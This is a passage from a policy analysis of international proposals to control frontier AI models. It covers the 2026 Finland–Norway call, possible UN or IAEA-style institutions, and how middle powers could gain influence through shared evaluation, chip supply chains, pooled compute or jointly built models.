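On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal for a different approach. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They make three requests:

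- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

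The first request is odd, because a company can promise to test its own models but can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. The third is cautious, since the signatories ask for an institution that could call a meeting about a dangerous model but not one that could stop the model. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

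The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call at launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds Japan and India to the absentees. So none of the governments with the most control over the leading laboratories had endorsed it. ChannelNews suggests that some absentees might want to lead their own initiative. France did so in November with the Paris Declaration, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

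Singapore hopes to gain safeguards that a smaller country could not secure alone. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the signatories are wasting time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This would probably produce results sooner, but Kenya and Singapore have no control over American prosecutors. They could join a new institution while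 the prosecutions went ahead.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. In WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he also encourages experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel, which had just published a brief on loss of human control. The official text of the call contains no voting rules, and the choice would matter a great deal because existing UN bodies vote very differently:

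- In the General Assembly, all 193 members have one vote each, and important questions need two-thirds of the votes. Its resolutions on AI would be recommendations, which a state could ignore.
- The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States, China, Britain and France, none of which signed the call at launch, each have a veto.
- A new treaty could create an agency with its own voting rules for the states that ratified it.

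Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's board has 35 members and takes most decisions by simple majority, so no state has a veto. The outgoing board designates 13 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22 by region. The statute counts the production of source materials such as uranium as part of that technology, which helped countries without nuclear weapons, such as Canada and Australia, win influential places.

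An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would qualify even if none of them trained a leading model. But about 145 of the IAEA's roughly 180 members have no board seat at any given time, and most developing countries would probably lack one in an AI agency too.

Of the two leading powers, the United States is harder to bring into such an agency. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, from November 2025, reports that Xi is campaigning for a world AI organisation and that Washington has rejected regulating AI through international bodies. China might find it easier than the United States to support a UN institution, though China would still have to let outsiders check its laboratories.

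| Design | Who can block a rule | Who is bound without a vote | Major developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | The United States in practice; nobody has published a voting rule | No outsider in law, but those that need the coalition's chips or models may have to accept its terms | Chinese developers |
| US-China agreement | Either government | Nobody else under a bilateral deal; every other member under the draft superintelligence treaty | European developers such as Mistral |
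| UN institution | Any permanent member in the Security Council; half the board in an agency like the IAEA | All states under a binding Council resolution, except the 15 that vote; agency members without a board seat | All American or Chinese developers, if their government stays out of a new agency |

### What middle powers can offer

Middle powers can increase their influence in any of these designs if they have something the leading powers want. Shared evaluation of models is the cheapest way to start. If twenty countries together hired 200 specialists at €150,000 each, they would spend €30 million a year on salaries, or €1.5 million per country, plus the cost of compute and secure offices. When a developer or a larger government told one of these countries that a model was safe, it could then argue from its own test results.

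Britain is the best evidence that a middle power can gain influence through skill in evaluating models. It has few of the leading developers, but its AI Security Institute is skilled enough that American officials assessed Kimi K3 jointly with it. This influence is limited because evaluators need the developer's permission, and perhaps an American licence, to test closed models. Shared evaluation would have more influence if the participating countries agreed to act on the results, for example by barring any model that failed from all their markets.

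Some middle powers also control inputs that chip factories need. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines use mirrors and lasers from Germany. South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals. Together these countries could demand a vote in the coalition, or guaranteed access to models, in return for continued supplies. Threatening to cut off supplies would cost them little, but doing so would lose them sales. The effect would also be slow, because machines already installed would keep running as long as somebody serviced them. ASML makes a key part of its machines, the light source, in California, which gives Washington leverage of its own.

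Middle powers can face costly retaliation, as the Netherlands did in 2025. In September its government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, because it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. China then stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting, and carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. A coalition could reduce the effect of such pressure if its members promised to share scarce supplies, but keeping that promise would also cost them money.

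Pooled compute is more expensive. Members would connect their public data centres or build new ones together, and each would be entitled to a share. They could run open-weight models for hospitals, test closed models or train their own. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, treats compute as a matter of secure supply, like the essentials her country stockpiles for emergencies (*Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*). She acknowledges that nobody can store computing power like grain, because machines age and depend on energy, networks and people.

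If every member needs the shared computing pool at once, as in a large cyberattack, the country hosting the data centre might put its own hospitals first. Members could use the kind of hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe to write each country's share into the chips' rules and require several signatures to change it. But the host government could still cut off the electricity. Spreading the pool over several countries would reduce that risk, although it would make large training runs slower and more complicated.

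Joint model development is the most ambitious option. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes it for "AI bridge powers", middle powers that would pool their resources to build competitive frontier models. According to the paper, the compute these countries have, plan or could obtain is probably enough for frontier models in the next few years, but they would probably need much more investment to keep up after that.

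The compute estimate is optimistic because private customers already use much of the 10 per cent of AI compute outside the United States and China. If the project could obtain a fifth of that 10 per cent, it would have 2 per cent of the world's total, compared with 75 per cent in the United States. Several developers share the American compute, so the gap between the project and any one of them would be smaller, but still large.

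The *Blueprint* also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. The figure shows that talent is widespread, but it includes people who moved to California years ago. The project would have to persuade them to return, competing with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

Costs would also rise quickly. If ten countries shared a model that cost €2 billion this year, each would pay €200 million. At the growth rate Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, a competitive model three years later would cost between €16 billion and €86 billion. The higher figure is nearly as much as the European Union's main research programme spends in seven years.

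*Frontier AI Initiative*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes a smaller European version, a non-profit research effort that France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch in early 2026. CFG supported the plan but warned that its success would depend on a clear mission, good security, capable leadership and a workable way to share resources. Those requirements are harder to meet with ten governments than with two and the Commission, especially when each government wants jobs and data centres at home.

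### Is owning a frontier model the only real independence?

Uppsala University (2026) sets out why a mid-sized country might want to own part of a frontier system. If it adopts foreign AI, it depends on whichever states control that AI. Those states could restrict the service, withhold the best capabilities or steal data, and would decide what values to build into the models. If the country avoids foreign AI to stay independent, it may fall irreversibly behind, economically and militarily. On this view, guaranteed access is no substitute for ownership, because the supplier can break the guarantee.

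The suspension of Fable 5 supports part of this argument, since customers in allied countries lost the model without warning. Selective withholding could be worse because it is harder to notice. A supplier might give its own army the best model and sell allies one that looked much the same but found fewer flaws in enemy software. An ally that lacked a comparable model or the staff to test for the difference might not find out until a crisis.

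A country that owns a frontier model still depends on others. It needs Taiwanese chips to train the next one, and attackers can still use somebody else's model against it. Valtonen explicitly separates Finland's need for secure computing power from the race for frontier AI. A hospital may need only an open-weight model on its own machines, whereas a cyber defence agency has a stronger case for owning the best model.

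Joint ownership also replaces one foreign veto with several. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter combat aircraft together so that they would not depend on American ones. Germany then held up a British sale of 48 Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024. Partners in a joint AI model could avoid that problem by giving each country its own copy of the weights and the right to run it without asking the others. Each copy would then need protection from theft, and one careless partner could let the shared model be stolen.
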